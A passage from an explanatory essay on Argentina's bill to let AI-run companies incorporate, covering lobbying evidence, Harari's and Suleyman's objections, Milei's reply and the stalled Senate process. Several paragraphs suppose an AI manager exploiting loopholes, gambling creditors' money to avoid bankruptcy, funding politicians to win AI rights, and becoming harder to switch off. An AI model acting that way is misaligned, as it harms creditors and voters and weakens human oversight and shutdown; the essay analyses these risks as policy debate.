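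Kargieman's role is the closest thing to a request from business, but it is weak evidence of a lobby. He suggested extra safeguards, which a businessman who only wanted easy protection from lawsuits would have had little reason to do, unless he thought they would help the idea pass. His involvement also doesn't establish that other companies wanted the law. Others drafted the bill, including the law professor Diego Duprat, who told Reuters that automated companies already exist in some forms, such as supermarkets without cashiers.

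Some critics have connected the bill with Peter Thiel, the American technology investor. They would need evidence, such as records of meetings or a draft that he or his staff worked on.

### A law in search of companies

In July, Reuters asked the presidency who was behind the bill. Its spokesperson said that no companies or investment commitments were connected with it, and that it aimed to make Argentina an attractive place to set up automated companies. The government has a reason to deny doing anyone a favour, but it also had a reason to name an investor if it had one, because that would have helped win support for the bill.

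Maria Gisele Cano, a corporate lawyer in the province of Buenos Aires, said she had received more than a dozen inquiries about the proposal from entrepreneurs in Argentina and abroad. The inquiries show some interest, but people who ask a lawyer about a bill have not yet put money into anything that depends on it. If the bill fails, they can use an ordinary company or incorporate in another country, and they lose only the price of a consultation. They also have no obvious way to find each other or share the cost of a campaign for the bill.

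The government is therefore courting beneficiaries who do not yet exist as a group. It hopes that a new law will create them, whereas New Jersey already had the trusts as customers. If that works, the five steps would happen in a different order, with the relaxation coming before the constituency. Owners of automated companies would then have a business to protect if a later government tried to repeal Article 14.

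The bill may not draw AI companies to Argentina. Lan Xuezhao, who invests in AI start-ups at Basis Set Ventures, told Reuters that AI entrepreneurs worry most about computing power, chips and energy. She thought light regulation could become attractive as the United States and Europe tightened their rules, but that the bill would not make Argentina an AI hub unless talented people moved there. The biggest AI investment planned in the country, a data centre by OpenAI and Sur Energy costing up to $25 billion, was announced the previous October, before the bill existed.

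Yonathan Arbel, who helped propose the A-corp, was more hopeful and thought Argentina could gain a "huge competitive advantage". He suggested giving AI agents a digital identity for dealing with people and companies, much like the certificate in the A-corp proposal.

### Harari, Suleyman and Milei's reply

The historian Yuval Noah Harari warned that companies run by AI would be hard to hold to account and could use their money to fund politicians. He argued that an AI manager would be good at finding loopholes and might behave recklessly because nobody can send it to prison. He compared such companies with the Dutch East India Company, which conquered territory in Asia.

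Milei answered on 18 June in an official statement, the Oficina del Presidente's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026). He mainly argued that a legal form makes AI systems easier to regulate, because a company has assets that a victim can claim, and a court can fine or dissolve it. If AI-run businesses are riskier than human-run ones, he wrote, knowing which assets can cover the harm they cause becomes more important. He would rather have a company to claim against than "no protection at all".

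As with the AIC, this argument is strongest for agents that nobody admits to owning. An identified company helps only if it has enough assets, and Article 14 doesn't specify how much it must have.

Milei thought Harari had contradicted himself. Harari had said that an AI manager would not fear prison, but also that it would do anything to avoid bankruptcy, which for an AI would be like death. Milei replied that a manager with so much to lose would obey the law and avoid risks, perhaps more than a human would.

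Both of Harari's claims can be true, because fear of bankruptcy can make a manager reckless once the company is in trouble. Suppose an automated company has $100,000 and owes $150,000. If its AI manager does nothing, the company goes bankrupt and the creditors get $100,000. The manager could instead make a bet with a 20% chance of turning the money into $300,000 and an 80% chance of losing it all. A manager that puts survival first will take the bet, although it cuts the creditors' expected payout from $100,000 to $30,000. Human managers sometimes do this too, which supports Milei's point that people also cheat and nobody proposes to abolish companies because of it. But a human manager who gambles with creditors' money still faces the threat of prison.

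Milei had the stronger argument in the exchange about the Dutch East India Company. The company had an army and could make treaties because the state had given it those powers, and an Argentine company would have neither. He concluded that governments are the real danger because they hold a monopoly on force, while companies must compete. He also expected AI to make it easier to start a business, which would lead to more and smaller firms.

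None of this rebuts the warning about politicians. American cryptocurrency firms had no monopoly of force either, and they still spent heavily on elections. An automated company with spare cash might do the same on the advice of its AI manager, within the limits of election law. It could then lobby for AI economic rights itself rather than rely on nominees, sponsors or token holders. Any human shareholders, though, would have to tolerate the company spending their profits on a cause that might give the AI system a claim to those profits.

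Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, also objected to Milei's idea. He feared that rights would make a dangerous AI system harder to switch off. The bill gives less reason for this fear than the *Financial Times* article did, because the rights would belong to the company, which its owners or a court could close.

### The Senate asks for a human

The Senate's General Legislation Committee began its hearings on 24 June. Sturzenegger saw no reason to think automated companies would be less safe than others (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). Senators raised doubts about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs (El Litoral, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*). The meeting ended without a committee report, which a bill normally needs before the full Senate votes on it.

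The bill then stalled until August. Technology entrepreneurs testified that month, according to the Senado de la Nación's *CON ABOGADOS Y EMPRENDEDORES, CONTINUÓ EL TRATAMIENTO SOBRE LA LEY GENERAL*. The company-law specialist Ricardo Nissen opposed the bill at the hearing where Kargieman spoke for it, and clashed with Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators. The headline of Perfil's *Fuerte cruce entre Patricia Bullrich y Ricardo Nissen* (2026) includes the accusation that the bill was meant to make people with money richer.

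Much of the opposition had nothing to do with AI and would have remained even if the government had deleted Article 14. La Prensa's *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* (2026) describes a hearing on 19 August at which registry officials from the provinces of La Pampa and La Rioja complained that the bill encroached on provincial powers. A law professor wanted large companies to have environmental and human-rights duties.

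At the same hearing, Bullrich announced that automated companies would need responsible humans. She was trying to win over allied senators who were reluctant to sign the committee report. According to El Cronista, their condition was that nobody could use AI to hide responsibility behind a computer program or the company's own assets.

Bullrich did not have final wording. She said "physical" people would be responsible, but she also spoke of having at least one *legal* person with enough expertise in the company's management. A legal person can be another company, so in the $400,000 example, the owner could appoint a management company with almost no money, and the customer might still not recover his other $350,000.

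If the responsible party has to be a human who pays the company's unpaid debts, hiring one becomes expensive. If there were a 2% chance each year of a $350,000 shortfall, the expected cost would be $7,000 a year, so the human would want at least that much, plus something for the time and worry. He would be a sponsor in the sense used earlier, and he would have reason to press for a limit on his liability. If he only has to supervise the agent, the fee could be much lower. But some of it would still be an intermediary's rent, and people who made a living from these fees might defend the requirement long after AI agents had stopped needing much supervision.

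### How much the government gave up

The allied senators won their concession before any vote by withholding their signatures, so a few doubtful legislators had more influence over the clause than the entrepreneurs who had testified for the bill. Sturzenegger reportedly agreed to the change and helped write it. No company seems to have protested, as one would expect if none had made plans that depended on full automation.

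But the opponents won little. The government kept the automated company, and if the lawyers who spoke to Reuters were right, the bill already required a human administrator. La Nación called the change a 180-degree turn, which describes the departure from Milei's article better than the departure from the original bill. The amendment shows that full automation had weak support, but it is poor evidence that the opposition could have blocked automated companies altogether.

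While the bill was waiting in the Senate, the government made some of its other changes to company law by regulation. A September resolution from the registration agency lets companies take up several unrelated activities and accept cryptocurrency as capital, according to Ámbito's *El Gobierno avanzó con varias de las modificaciones que propuso en junio* (2026). It also ended the rule that a professional had to certify a new company's papers in advance, and with it the fees for those certificates, which were an intermediary's rent. Ámbito doesn't list automated companies among the changes, perhaps because a new legal category needs an act of Congress.

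Ámbito reported on 25 September that the bill still had no date for a vote. It attributed the delay to extra scrutiny of Sturzenegger's proposals after the government was embarrassed by one of them, a labour-law clause that let employers halve the pay of some sick workers. There seems to be no report of a committee or floor vote since then. The Senate held its last ordinary session of the year on 26 and 27 November, and Infobae's account of the votes, *Además de las leyes de Ludopatía I y II, el Senado aprobó* (2026), does not mention the companies bill.

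Milei then called Congress into extraordinary session for December, but left the companies bill off his list of eleven items. The list, reported in Ámbito's *Presupuesto 2027, Súper RIGI, ley de Soberanía y más* (2026), includes the budget, biofuels and another of Sturzenegger's bills, which would repeal more than 70 old laws. During an extraordinary session, Congress may take up only items the president has listed, as El Litoral's *Con Presupuesto y reforma electoral en la mira, el gobierno convocó* (2026) explains. Unless Milei adds the companies bill, the Senate cannot return to it before ordinary sessions resume in March 2027.
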